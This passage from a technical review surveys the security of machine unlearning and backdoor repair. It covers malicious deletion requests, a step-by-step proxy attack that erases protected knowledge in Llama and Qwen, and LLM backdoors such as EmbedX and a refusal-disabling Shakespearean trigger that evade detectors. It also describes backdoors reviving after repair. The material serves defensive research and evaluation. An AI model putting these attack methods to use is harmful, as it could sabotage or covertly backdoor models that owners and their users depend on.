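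Attacks on real networks needed far fewer requests. Huang, Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNeXt-50 trained on ImageNet, submitting between 10 and 100 images at a time. After an honest request of the same size, the CIFAR-10 model's test accuracy was about 87% to 88%. The worst malicious requests reduced test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. The model owner processed up to 128 images together, so each request took a single step of gradient ascent.

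Adding a term that protects the retain set did not help. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the retain set still fell by at least 89 percentage points in the worst cases, whether the owner also trained on it or penalised changes to the model's outputs on it. The attacker could also concentrate the damage on one class while accuracy on the others fell by less than 10 points.

The results for attackers without access to the weights are less clear. The paper's abstract reports test accuracy as low as 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on ImageNet, but the largest CIFAR-10 drop in its results table is 38 points, which would leave about half of the test images correctly classified. Forget sets designed on a different CIFAR-10 model also worked, though less well. Such sets lowered accuracy on the retain set by up to 68 points when they contained 10 images, but by less than 4 points when they contained 100.

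All of these tests used gradient ascent or close variants. An owner who retrains after each deletion request is immune, because the altered picture is not in the training data and there is nothing to remove.

### Why near-copies pass the checks

The obvious defence is to reject any picture that isn't in the training data. An ordinary file hash, a short code calculated from the exact contents of a file, would do this at almost no cost. But changing a single pixel changes the hash completely, so the owner would also reject honest people who had re-saved or compressed their photographs. Huang, Liu and colleagues therefore tested six checks that allow some difference:

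- Average hashing shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records which squares are brighter than average.
- Difference hashing records whether each square is brighter than the one beside it.
- Perceptual hashing records the picture's coarse pattern of frequencies.
- Wavelet hashing does much the same with a different mathematical transform.
- LPIPS compares the features that an image-recognition network computes for the two pictures.
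- Pixel distance compares the colour values directly and needs a stored copy of every training image.

Each check accepts a request if its distance from a stored image is below a threshold. To represent honest users, the researchers saved the real images as JPEG files at various quality levels. They then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious request is further from the stored data than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect check scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

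Most scores were above 0.7 when the attacker could change the images without limit. Keeping the changes small often brought the scores well below 0.5 and made the attack only slightly less effective. LPIPS was among the best checks against the unrestricted attack but the worst against the stealthy one.

A score below 0.5 means that the malicious pictures resemble the stored ones more closely than honest JPEG copies do. The attacker chooses each change for its effect on the model, so these smaller changes can do much more harm than the incidental ones that JPEG compression makes throughout a picture. Any threshold loose enough to accept the compressed copies will therefore accept the attack. The owner can't reject the closest matches instead, because an honest user who kept the original file would match it exactly.

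A better defence is to use the submitted picture only to find the record. The owner searches the stored training data for the closest match and unlearns the stored copy, so the altered pixels never reach the model. If people uploaded their data through an account, a record number would identify the stored copy without a picture.

This requires the owner to keep the training data. For CIFAR-10, the images take up about 154 megabytes, compared with 0.4 megabytes for a 64-bit hash of each one. The difference matters for web-scale datasets, but many owners have to keep the data anyway, because retraining, SISA, and every method that trains on the retain set need it.

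Matching deletion requests against stored copies doesn't remove all the danger, because an attacker can still choose which genuine images to delete. Huang, Liu and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 images and unlearned each set with gradient ascent. A typical set left an error of 3.8% on the retain set, but the worst left 30.9%. An attacker can exploit this only by controlling a suitable set of training images. The choice of images mattered much less with exact retraining, although its effect grew slightly with larger forget sets. Matching also doesn't stop a camouflage attack, because the images it asks to delete really are in the training data.

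### Valid requests that erase something else

Over-unlearning means removing more than a deletion request covers. It can happen by accident, but *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use it as an attack on language models. The model's owner would refuse a request to delete knowledge of a protected subject, so the attacker requests the deletion of other subjects that the model represents in a similar way, which the paper calls proxies.

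A language model has to represent far more subjects than its activation vectors have dimensions, so the directions it uses for them overlap. Changing the weights to erase one subject can then damage another. To find suitable proxies, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Put the name of each subject into the same set of questions, and record the activations for the name in every layer.
2. Rescale the activations so that directions shared by nearly all subjects no longer dominate. Without this step, almost every pair would look similar.
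3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each protected subject and each subject that the owner is willing to delete. The method counts a pair as overlapping if the similarity reaches 0.9 in at least one layer.
4. Discard pairs that overlap in very few layers, which may be coincidences, and pairs that overlap in very many, because deleting such a subject would damage the model in general. Request the deletion of the closest remaining proxies.

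Li, Zhu and colleagues drew the proxies from up to 100,000 entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The targets were general facts, medical terms and social groups. The researchers unlearned the proxies from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation. A larger language model scored the answers to three questions about each subject, such as "What is X?", from 0 to 1.

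In the strongest case, Llama's score on social groups fell from 0.85 to 0.28, although nobody had asked for their deletion. Scores on unrelated subjects fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The damaged model often still answered fluently, but described Australia as a science-fiction film and a child as a web-programming tool. Across all twelve combinations of model, subject area and method, the targets' scores fell by 0.33 points on average. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen subjects lowered those scores by only 0.05.

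The attacker does not need the owner's weights. Using Qwen-2.5-3B to choose proxies for Qwen-2.5-7B lowered the targets' scores by 0.09 to 0.17, and using a 14-billion-parameter model lowered them by 0.15 to 0.29. Both substitutes come from the same family as Qwen-2.5-7B, so the experiments do not cover an attacker who has only an unrelated model.

A person reviewing the requests would find little to object to. The names of proxies and targets shared few letter sequences, averaging an overlap of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their meanings were more alike, at 0.66, but Li, Zhu and colleagues do not give the figure for random pairs for comparison.

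The evidence that overlap causes the damage is good but incomplete. In one test, linked pairs had a similarity of almost 1 for the names alone but only 0.26 when the names appeared in questions, compared with 0.13 for unrelated pairs. The comparison with random deletions matched the number of requests but not how thoroughly the model forgot them. The damage depends heavily on unlearning strength. In a separate test on Llama, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the targets' scores by 0.07 and eight passes lowered them by 0.86. The owner can't solve the problem with a gentler deletion, because the requested subjects then survive too, with their scores falling by 0.03 after one pass and 0.80 after eight.

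### SAUP: restoring what the deletion damaged

The same paper proposes a defence called SAUP, which leaves the unlearning method unchanged and adds a step before it and another after it. The owner needs a list of subjects to protect. Before a deletion, SAUP uses the attacker's method to measure how much the requested subjects overlap with each subject on the list, and marks the protected subjects that are at risk.

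After the deletion, SAUP trains the model on correct answers about those subjects. Doing this alone would also bring back the deleted knowledge, for the same reason that the deletion damaged the protected knowledge. The training therefore minimises

λ_V L_V + λ_R L_R − λ_U L_U + λ_D L_D

where the λs are positive constants. L_V is the loss on the subjects at risk, L_R the loss on unrelated subjects, and L_U the loss on the deleted ones, which SAUP tries to keep high. L_D measures how far the representations of protected and deleted subjects still overlap, and reducing it moves the deleted subject's representation away from the protected one.

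SAUP also changes the direction of each training step. Let g_V be the gradient for the protected subject and g_U the gradient for the deleted one. When the two agree, SAUP subtracts the shared part:

g_V − (⟨g_V, g_U⟩ / ‖g_U‖²) g_U

If g_V is (2, 1) and g_U is (1, 0), SAUP removes the shared part, (2, 0), which leaves (0, 1). A small step along this remaining gradient helps the protected subject without directly restoring the deleted one. When g_V and g_U point in opposing directions, SAUP leaves g_V unchanged.

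The table averages the published scores over the three subject areas and two unlearning methods.

| Model and subjects | Before the attack | After the attack | After SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, protected | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Llama, requested for deletion | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Llama, unrelated | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, protected | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Qwen, requested for deletion | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
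| Qwen, unrelated | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

SAUP restored most of the protected knowledge. On Llama, it also undid about two-fifths of the requested deletion, which would be hard to justify to someone with a legal right to have their data erased. On Qwen, it revived very little of the deleted knowledge, but the original deletion had been weak. The extra constraints help limit this revival. In a test on Llama with social groups, training only on the protected subjects brought the deleted ones back to 0.58, whereas the full method held them at 0.37 but restored slightly less of the protected knowledge.

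A simpler defence is to test the model on the protected subjects after the deletion and retrain it on any where its performance has dropped. Li, Zhu and colleagues compared this method with SAUP on Llama. Testing with one question per subject missed 25% to 35% of the subjects that SAUP had marked as at risk, and testing with three questions missed 5% to 18%. Some of these may have been false alarms by SAUP, since overlap does not prove damage. More importantly, repairing the model with the simpler method restored more of the deleted knowledge than SAUP did in all three subject areas.

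SAUP protects only what is on the owner's list. In these experiments, the researchers used a full dataset as the list and drew the targets from it, so the list always included them. A real owner would have to anticipate which subjects an attacker might choose and prepare correct answers about them. None of the attackers tried to evade SAUP, for instance by looking for proxies that damage the target without crossing SAUP's similarity threshold.

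### Accepting a name instead of a text

Many unlearning methods for language models rely on the person requesting deletion to supply the text that the model should forget, which gives an attacker considerable control. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes an attack that adds a trigger to some of that text. The model then passes the usual tests for forgetting, but the trigger brings the knowledge back.

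Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, propose that users should provide only an anchor, such as a name or a one-line description. Their method, MAGE, then makes its own forget set from what the model already knows:

1. Ask the model about the subject ten times and extract the names and events in its answers. Keep those that appear in at least 20% of the answers, on the assumption that one-off mentions are noise.
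2. Repeat the questions for each item kept, always in connection with the original subject. The result is a graph in which stronger links join items that the model often mentions together.
3. Follow random paths through the graph, favouring the strong links, and have the model write a question and answer for each link it crosses. The answer is always the subject to be forgotten.
4. Write similar questions about neighbouring subjects that the model should continue to answer correctly.

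The owner can use these questions with any standard unlearning method. The attacker has no text to hide a trigger in, and a reviewer only has to check who is asking and whether they are entitled to the deletion. The user also avoids sending the owner another copy of the private information.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested MAGE on facts about famous people in Llama-2-7B. With negative preference optimisation, the model's recall score for these facts fell from 0.68 to 0.33. Training instead on questions that GPT-4o had written from Wikipedia pages reduced it to 0.37, so the model's own knowledge was a sufficient source of training questions. Varying the share of correct statements in the forget set from none to all changed the results only slightly.

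But the same deletion lowered the score on neighbouring subjects from 0.69 to 0.40, and on a general trivia test from 0.41 to 0.17. The Wikipedia questions did similar damage, which suggests the unlearning method was mainly responsible. Gradient ascent harmed neighbouring subjects less, leaving their score at 0.64, but the score on the facts to be forgotten was still 0.54.

MAGE had less material to use when the model knew little about a subject. In a benchmark of invented authors, gradient ascent with the original texts reduced the average probability of the correct answers from 0.995 to 0.035, while MAGE reduced it only to 0.149. Building the graph took up to about 880 queries per famous person and 140 per invented author.

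The security benefit is still untested, because none of the experiments included a malicious request. An anchor should stop attacks that depend on crafted text, including a language-model version of *Unlearn and Burn*. It cannot stop the proxy attack, which needs only the names of subjects the owner is willing to delete. Combining MAGE with a check like SAUP's would address both, but the damage to neighbouring subjects suggests SAUP might then have a lot to repair.

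### What a deletion gives away

A deletion can also expose the data it is meant to protect. In the earlier example, a model learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The owner publishes the mean of 4, deletes the 10 and publishes the new mean of 2. Anyone who knows that the count fell from four to three can calculate the deleted number as 4 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 10. This works even though the unlearning was exact and neither model reveals the number by itself.

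In a linear model with a squared loss, an attacker who knows or can estimate the Hessian of the retained data can recover a deleted example, up to its scale, from the change in the weights. Multiplying that change by the Hessian gives the gradient of the deleted example's loss, which is the example itself multiplied by the model's error on it. Deep networks do not allow such a simple calculation, but Li, Zhu and colleagues cite several attacks that reconstruct deleted data by comparing the model before and after unlearning.

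A certificate of unlearning limits the difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one, so it does not rule out an attack that compares the unlearned model with its predecessor to learn about the deleted examples. Deleting examples in batches makes this attack harder, because the comparison then reveals only their combined effect. Adding enough noise to every published model gives stronger protection but reduces accuracy.

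People who never asked for a deletion may be exposed as well. If a system publishes the highest salary in a company and the person who earns it has their data deleted, an exact update publishes the second-highest salary, which had been hidden. Huang, Liu and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found in machine-learning models that removing the examples most vulnerable to privacy attacks exposed others that had been safe. Li, Zhu and colleagues cite work in which comparing a model before and after deletion made it easier to tell whether a retained example had been in the training data.

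Comparing a model before and after a deletion can help both an attacker and an auditor. Muhammed Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *How Secure Is Forgetting?*, note that researchers use membership inference both to attack unlearning systems and to check that they work. An owner who publishes both versions so that outsiders can verify a deletion therefore also lets them investigate the deleted data. Having a trusted auditor compare the versions privately would avoid this, but the people who asked for the deletion would have to rely on the auditor's word.

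## Whether a repair holds against other attacks and later training

People who design a repair usually choose the attacks they test it on, and they tend to measure the result right after the repair. A model's owner also has to worry about untested attacks and the effects of further training.

### What a fair test involves

A repair that stops one attack may fail against another. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, adversarial neuron pruning nearly stopped an attack triggered by a white square in the corner of the image, but not one that used a blended trigger. A fair test therefore uses several kinds of attack, each first shown to work on the unrepaired model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planned to include the image-warping attack WaNet, but at the planned strength it succeeded only 0.7% of the time on MNIST and 3.0% on Fashion-MNIST, so any repair would have appeared to stop it. They raised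 the strength and disclosed the change. On Fashion-MNIST the attack still succeeded only 41% of the time, below the 50% minimum they had set in advance, so they did not count those results.

In one set of tests with four backdoors, the backdoors' success rates after SCRUB were at most 4.9% when the defender knew all the poison, but 47% to 93% when the defender knew half of it.

The choice of settings can exaggerate how well a method works even more than the choice of attack. Across Wu and Wang's four combinations of settings, adversarial neuron pruning left a blended trigger with success rates from 0.5% to 65%. Someone who has these results can pick the best combination and report 0.5%. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure these rates, and picking a combination at random would leave a success rate of 24% on average. Testers can avoid this problem by fixing the settings before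 they run the attack, or by choosing them based on something the owner can measure, such as clean accuracy.

Computation also needs a stated limit. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) timed over 20 unlearning methods on the same task. SCRUB took 3% of the time needed for retraining, and Selective Synaptic Dampening took 0.8%. Amnesiac took 39% of the retraining time but needed 428 gigabytes of stored weight updates. L-CODEC took eight times as long as retraining.

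The hardest requirement for a defence is to withstand an attacker who knows how it works. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call for tests of this and cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if its design is known. Neither their experiments nor *MUBox* includes an attacker who redesigns the attack after studying each defence, so both may overstate how well the defences work.

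### Wrong labels and backdoors favour different methods

*MUBox* runs 23 unlearning methods, each with the settings from its original paper. For its poisoning tests, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 data containing one of two kinds of poison. In the label attack, they mislabelled 2,500 or 5,000 images by swapping labels between fixed pairs of classes. In the backdoor attack, they added a small corner patch to 5,000 images and labelled them all as class 0. Every method received the complete list of poisoned images.

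The table lists some of the methods whose results differed. SalUn updates only the weights that matter most to the forget set. FCS and NIU were entries in a 2023 unlearning competition. Boundary Shrink moves the border between classes.

| Method | Swapped labels | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| SCRUB, SalUn | Removed, with accuracy preserved | Removed, with accuracy preserved |
| FCS | Removed, with accuracy preserved | Still succeeds 35% of the time |
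| NIU | Among the best with 2,500 wrong labels | Success rate stays high |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | Removed, but accuracy falls | Removed, with accuracy preserved |
| Boundary Shrink | With 5,000 wrong labels, the model still gives nearly all of them | Removed, with accuracy preserved |
| L-CODEC | Removed, but accuracy falls | Model calls everything class 0 |

An owner who chose a method from the label tests might pick FCS and be left with a working backdoor. Selective Synaptic Dampening has the opposite weakness. It showed the same weakness in Goel and colleagues' experiments, and the regularity axis that Schoepf and colleagues proposed would predict it. Results also depended on the number of wrong labels. A method that pushes weights towards zero failed to remove 2,500 wrong labels but struck the best balance of all the methods with 5,000. The paper does not explain this reversal.

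The fixed settings in *MUBox* help to show how much a method depends on tuning. When Li, Thuraisingham and Wei used Selective Synaptic Dampening to delete a whole class of clean images, test accuracy was 83.8%, close to the retrained model's 84.2%. When they deleted 1,000 clean images drawn from all the classes, it was 50.1%, compared with 92.9% after retraining. Goel and colleagues had tuned the method separately for each result. Published settings can also be unfair to a method, since its designers may have chosen them for a different network. *MUBox* is therefore a good guide to what happens when an owner copies a method from a paper, but it may understate what careful tuning could achieve.

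The backdoor test was easy in other ways. The model's owner knew every poisoned example, the trigger was a visible patch, and the test included no clean-label attack like Witches' Brew, whose effects Pawelczyk and colleagues found hard to remove.

### A backdoor in the embedding layer

A language model looks up each token's starting vector in a table called the embedding layer. The EmbedX attack places its trigger in this table, so that several unrelated tokens can set off the same backdoor. Li, Liu and colleagues tested it on two Llama models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with about 4 billion. The models classified film reviews by sentiment or news articles by subject. The attack succeeded every time in all 18 combinations of model, task and trigger token, while accuracy on inputs without a trigger stayed between 90% and 96%.

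| Defence | How it works | Result against EmbedX |
|---|---|---|
| BEAT | Flags inputs that change the model's response to a harmful request | Catches 0% to 2% of triggered inputs when it wrongly flags 5% of clean ones |
| BEEAR | Finds a shift in the activations that imitates the trigger, then trains against it | Success rate falls from 100% to 82% |
| Safe LoRA | Moves the fine-tuned weights towards those of a safety-trained model | Success rates of 0%, 51%, 80%, 99.8%, 100% and 100% in six tests |
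| Antidote | Removes weights that matter most to harmful answers | Almost no change in six Llama tests; falls of 37 and 55 points in two Qwen tests |

The BEEAR figure comes from the paper that introduced EmbedX, and Li, Liu and colleagues did not repeat that test. EmbedX uses extra constraints to make its trigger harder to notice. Without them, BEEAR cut the attack's success rate to 44.5%, so the constraints nearly doubled the success rate after BEEAR.

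BEAT did badly partly because it was designed to detect backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, while EmbedX changes a classification and doesn't affect refusals. BEAT's designers reported an average AUROC of 99.6% on the backdoors it was built for (50% is guessing). In the best of the six tests, its AUROC still reached 92.6%, but about 5% of clean inputs scored higher than nearly all the triggered ones, so any threshold with few false alarms missed the attack.

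BEAT also failed on a backdoor of the kind it was built for, so a mismatch between detector and backdoor can't be the whole explanation. When the trigger was a passage of Shakespearean text that turned off refusals, BEAT's AUROC was 74% on one safety-trained model and 49% on another. On two models without safety training, it was 4% and 10%. With an AUROC that low, reversing the detector's scores would make it useful, but a defender would need some triggered inputs to know to reverse them.

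Li, Liu and colleagues argue that Safe LoRA and Antidote failed because neither changes the embedding layer. A second backdoor, LoRATK, gives some support to the idea that location matters. It sits entirely in the feed-forward layers of an adapter, a small set of added weights that people share online. Safe LoRA did change those weights, but it lowered the attack's success rate by at most about four percentage points, leaving it at 87% to 93%. They suggest that safety training mainly affects the attention layers, so comparison with a safety-trained model gives little information about what to correct in other layers. A repair is therefore likely to fail if it doesn't change the weights that contain the backdoor, or if its method can't distinguish good from bad in those weights.

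The backdoor's location does not explain every result. After applying Safe LoRA, the researchers put EmbedX's trigger vectors back into the embedding layer, so the test measured whether the rest of the model still responded to them. In one case the model no longer responded, and in another it responded about half the time. Fine-tuning had evidently stored part of the backdoor in weights that Safe LoRA could change. Antidote's two successes should also be treated with caution, because the Qwen model classified only about half of the clean texts correctly even before the repair.

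The model affected the outcome as much as the attack did. Against the Shakespearean trigger, Antidote cut the success rate from 84% to 44% on the safety-trained 3-billion-parameter Llama. On the version without safety training, it raised the rate from 64% to 98%, and the share of harmful requests answered without any trigger rose from 4% to 88%. BEEAR eliminated the same backdoor from one Qwen model but left it working 55% of the time on a Llama model.

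These comparisons are rough because the same attack on the safety-trained Qwen model had a starting success rate of 56%, 21%, 8% or 4% in different parts of the study. Some tests also used only 50 prompts, so a fall from 8% to 0% in those tests is a difference of four prompts.

### Suppressing a behaviour and removing it

A model can have a low attack success rate straight after a repair whether the backdoor has been removed or only suppressed. The repaired CIFAR-10 model may no longer detect the white corner pixels at all, or its early layers may still detect them while a change in the last layer stops that signal from producing the answer "aeroplane". In the second case, a small change to the weights could make the backdoor work again.

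In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) divide unlearning for language models into three levels. Behavioural suppression stops the unwanted output under ordinary prompts. Representation-level attenuation also weakens the internal features behind it. True forgetting makes the model equivalent to one retrained without the data. They conclude that removing a backdoor requires true forgetting, because the attacker knows the trigger, and that none of the methods they reviewed reliably achieves it.

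This standard is stricter than some model owners need. Suppressing the backdoor is enough if outsiders can only send inputs to the model, nobody trains it again, and no input brings the backdoor back. The standard is also the wrong one when some of the poison is still hidden.

### Backdoors that return after repair

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether repaired image classifiers relearn a backdoor faster than models that never had one. They used BackdoorBench to run four attacks on three datasets, poisoning 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data. The repairs included adversarial neuron pruning, I-BAU, the fine-tuning method FST and a method that reconstructs the trigger.

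All the repairs produced a very low attack success rate, but the backdoor came back quickly in every case when the researchers briefly trained the models on a small set of images, a few of which carried the trigger and the false label. The attack success rate rose to an average of about 82% in models repaired with adversarial neuron pruning and 85% in those repaired with FST. A clean model given the same training did not acquire the backdoor, so the extra images alone can't explain its return.

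The attack's success rate did stay low after the further training when the defender knew the exact trigger and had repaired the model by training it on triggered images with correct labels. Repairing the model with a reconstructed trigger did not give the same protection.

To find the cause, Min and colleagues looked at the models on the straight line between the backdoored weights and the repaired ones:

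θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_backdoored + tθ_repaired

Along the line from the backdoored model (t = 0) to the repaired one (t = 1), ordinary repairs had not moved the model far enough from the region where the backdoor works, so a little training could return it there. Training with the true trigger had moved the model farther from that region.

The later training in this experiment used triggered images, which an honest user's new data would not contain. But an attacker who can poison the new data could add them, and the owner could include them by accident. In the running case, an owner who has found 350 of the 500 altered images still has the other 150 in the retain set, and later training on that set will use them again.

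Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors in repaired models by making small changes to each triggered image. They did not alter the weights, but they needed a copy of them to prepare the changes. An early version also fooled clean models, so it was an ordinary attack on image classifiers and not evidence of a leftover backdoor. They then added a penalty to discourage changes that fooled clean models.

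### Deleted images and classes that return

A model can regain what it unlearned even if later training includes none of the deleted data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) had a ResNet-18 unlearn 500 unusual aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10. A model retrained without these pictures still recognises typical ones, but is right about the unusual ones only about half the time.

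After unlearning, several methods, including SCRUB and random relabelling, brought accuracy on the deleted pictures down to around 50%, the same as for the retrained model. Fine-tuning each model on the retain set alone then raised that accuracy to nearly 100% in the unlearned models but left it unchanged in the retrained one. The unlearned models cannot have learned the deleted pictures from the retain set, or the retrained model would have improved too, so the information must have remained in their weights. Results were similar with unusual pictures from all ten classes, and on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette. Fine-tuning on new images instead of the retain set made the effect somewhat weaker.

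A retrained model is an equally important control when a whole class is deleted. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tested whether an unlearned class can be restored without any real images. They updated only the last layer, using artificial points in the model's internal feature space. After unlearning with several leading methods, the class could largely be restored this way with little loss of accuracy on the others.

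That alone doesn't prove that the model retained information about the class. Features learned from cats, dogs and deer may be enough to distinguish horses, even in a model that was never trained on them. Dehghani and colleagues therefore ran the same test on a model retrained without the class and subtracted its score from that of each unlearned model. The difference was positive for only some of the unlearning methods, so part of what looks like incomplete forgetting is ordinary generalisation.

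Another way to look for leftovers is to change the input slightly. *The Unseen Threat* defines the residual knowledge around a deleted image x with label y as

r = P(unlearned model gives y on x′) / P(retrained model gives y on x′)

where x′ is a randomly altered copy of x. A value above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises altered copies more often than a retrained model does. On CIFAR-10, with changes too small to notice, more than 7% of the deleted images still showed residual knowledge. Two separately retrained models would also disagree about some altered images, so the 7% is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds that background rate.

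The paper also proves that some disagreement is inevitable even after certified unlearning, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If the changes to the input are large enough, the proof gives a minimum probability of disagreement close to

2δ / (1 − e^(−ε))

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 this is about 0.003%. The proof also assumes that the two models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs. The experiments are better evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is.

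### What makes removal last

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the unlearned weights that predicts whether deleted data will return. The best predictor was their distance from the original weights. SCRUB and random relabelling moved the weights very little, while methods that also shrink the weights moved them further and were better at preventing the data from returning.

They also examined the straight line between the weights of the original and unlearned models, as Min and colleagues had done for backdoors. Between the original model and a retrained one, accuracy collapses partway along the line, which shows that the two lie in separate regions of good weights. SCRUB produced no such barrier. A method designed to create one did so, but it moved the weights only a short distance and was less resistant than methods that moved them further.

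The distance a repair moves the weights can't prove removal, though. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, moves the weights a long way without changing what the model computes. *MUBox* instead measured the distance to the retrained model, and two methods with the same distance had test accuracies of 82.4% and 91.5%.

Storing a language model's weights at lower precision can bring back unlearned knowledge, according to earlier work cited by Siddiqui and colleagues. Small weight changes during unlearning may also explain this effect. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and both round to 0.5, rounding undoes the change. Siddiqui and colleagues did not see this effect in their image classifiers.

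Their two most durable methods follow directly from the importance of distance. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes the model on the retain set. The other method, Weight Dist Reg, minimises

L_retain(θ) − c‖θ − θ₀‖

where θ₀ stands for the original weights and c is a positive constant. The first term preserves accuracy and the second rewards moving away. Both resisted the return of deleted images much better than earlier methods, including TAR, which other researchers had designed to protect language models against later fine-tuning and which added no protection here.

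The method in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly mixes the current weights with random ones. If each step keeps 90% of the old weights, less than 1% of the original model is left after 44 steps. As the number of steps grows, the method approaches retraining from a fresh starting point.

For backdoors, Min and colleagues propose Path-Aware Minimization. It reconstructs the trigger and calculates its updates at a point on the line between the backdoored and repaired models, which pushes the repair further along that line. They report low attack success rates after further training and good accuracy on clean data. The method may not work against triggers it cannot reconstruct.

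### What durability costs

In Siddiqui and colleagues' tests, the methods that best resisted relearning also had the lowest test accuracy. They describe this as a basic conflict between resistance and accuracy. Their main experiments ran each method for 100 epochs, a third of the 300 used for the original training, although they report that their own methods were ahead of the others after one epoch.

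*Erase or Hide?* (2025) measures the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in language models by varying the strength of a penalty meant to make unlearning robust. At 0.0001, attacks easily recovered the forgotten facts. At 0.001, the model resisted them better without an obvious loss. At 0.01, accuracy fell on new questions, and at 1.0 it also fell on the questions used to preserve the model's knowledge. The researchers compared these values using the recovery attacks themselves, so a model owner facing a different attack might need a different setting.

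*The Unseen Threat* gives more exact figures for its own method, RURK, which combines ordinary training on the retain set with gradient ascent on slightly altered copies of the deleted images. In the test below, a ResNet-18 unlearned half of one CIFAR-10 class. The gap is the average difference from a retrained model on four measures: accuracy on retained, deleted and test images, and the result of a membership inference attack. Relearning time is the number of further training epochs the model needs to fit the deleted images about as well as the original model did.

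| Method | Test accuracy | Average gap (points) | Relearning time (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 93.3% | 0 | 17.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 92.0% | 2.7 | 1 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 88.6% | 20.7 | 7.3 |
| Noisy training | 90.7% | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| SCRUB | 92.7% | 4.8 | More than 30 |
| RURK | 92.6% | 2.7 | More than 30 |

NegGrad+ and RURK look equally good on the usual measures, but the NegGrad+ model relearned the deleted images in one epoch, while the RURK model had not relearned them after 30. The RURK model's accuracy was 0.7 points below the retrained model's and 2.2 points below the original model's. It was also slower to relearn the images than the retrained model. That difference from retraining could matter for privacy, but the owner of a backdoored model would probably welcome it.

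SCRUB's result seems to contradict Siddiqui and colleagues, who found that the model could label its deleted pictures correctly again after fine-tuning on the retain set, but the two tests measure different things. Relearning time runs until the loss is within 5% of its original value, which is close to zero for memorised images, and a model can give the right label long before that. The forget sets also differed, as one contained unusual pictures and the other a random half of a class. A repair that passes one relearning test may therefore fail another.

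Neither study deleted poisoned images, so their figures for accuracy and relearning may not carry over to backdoors.
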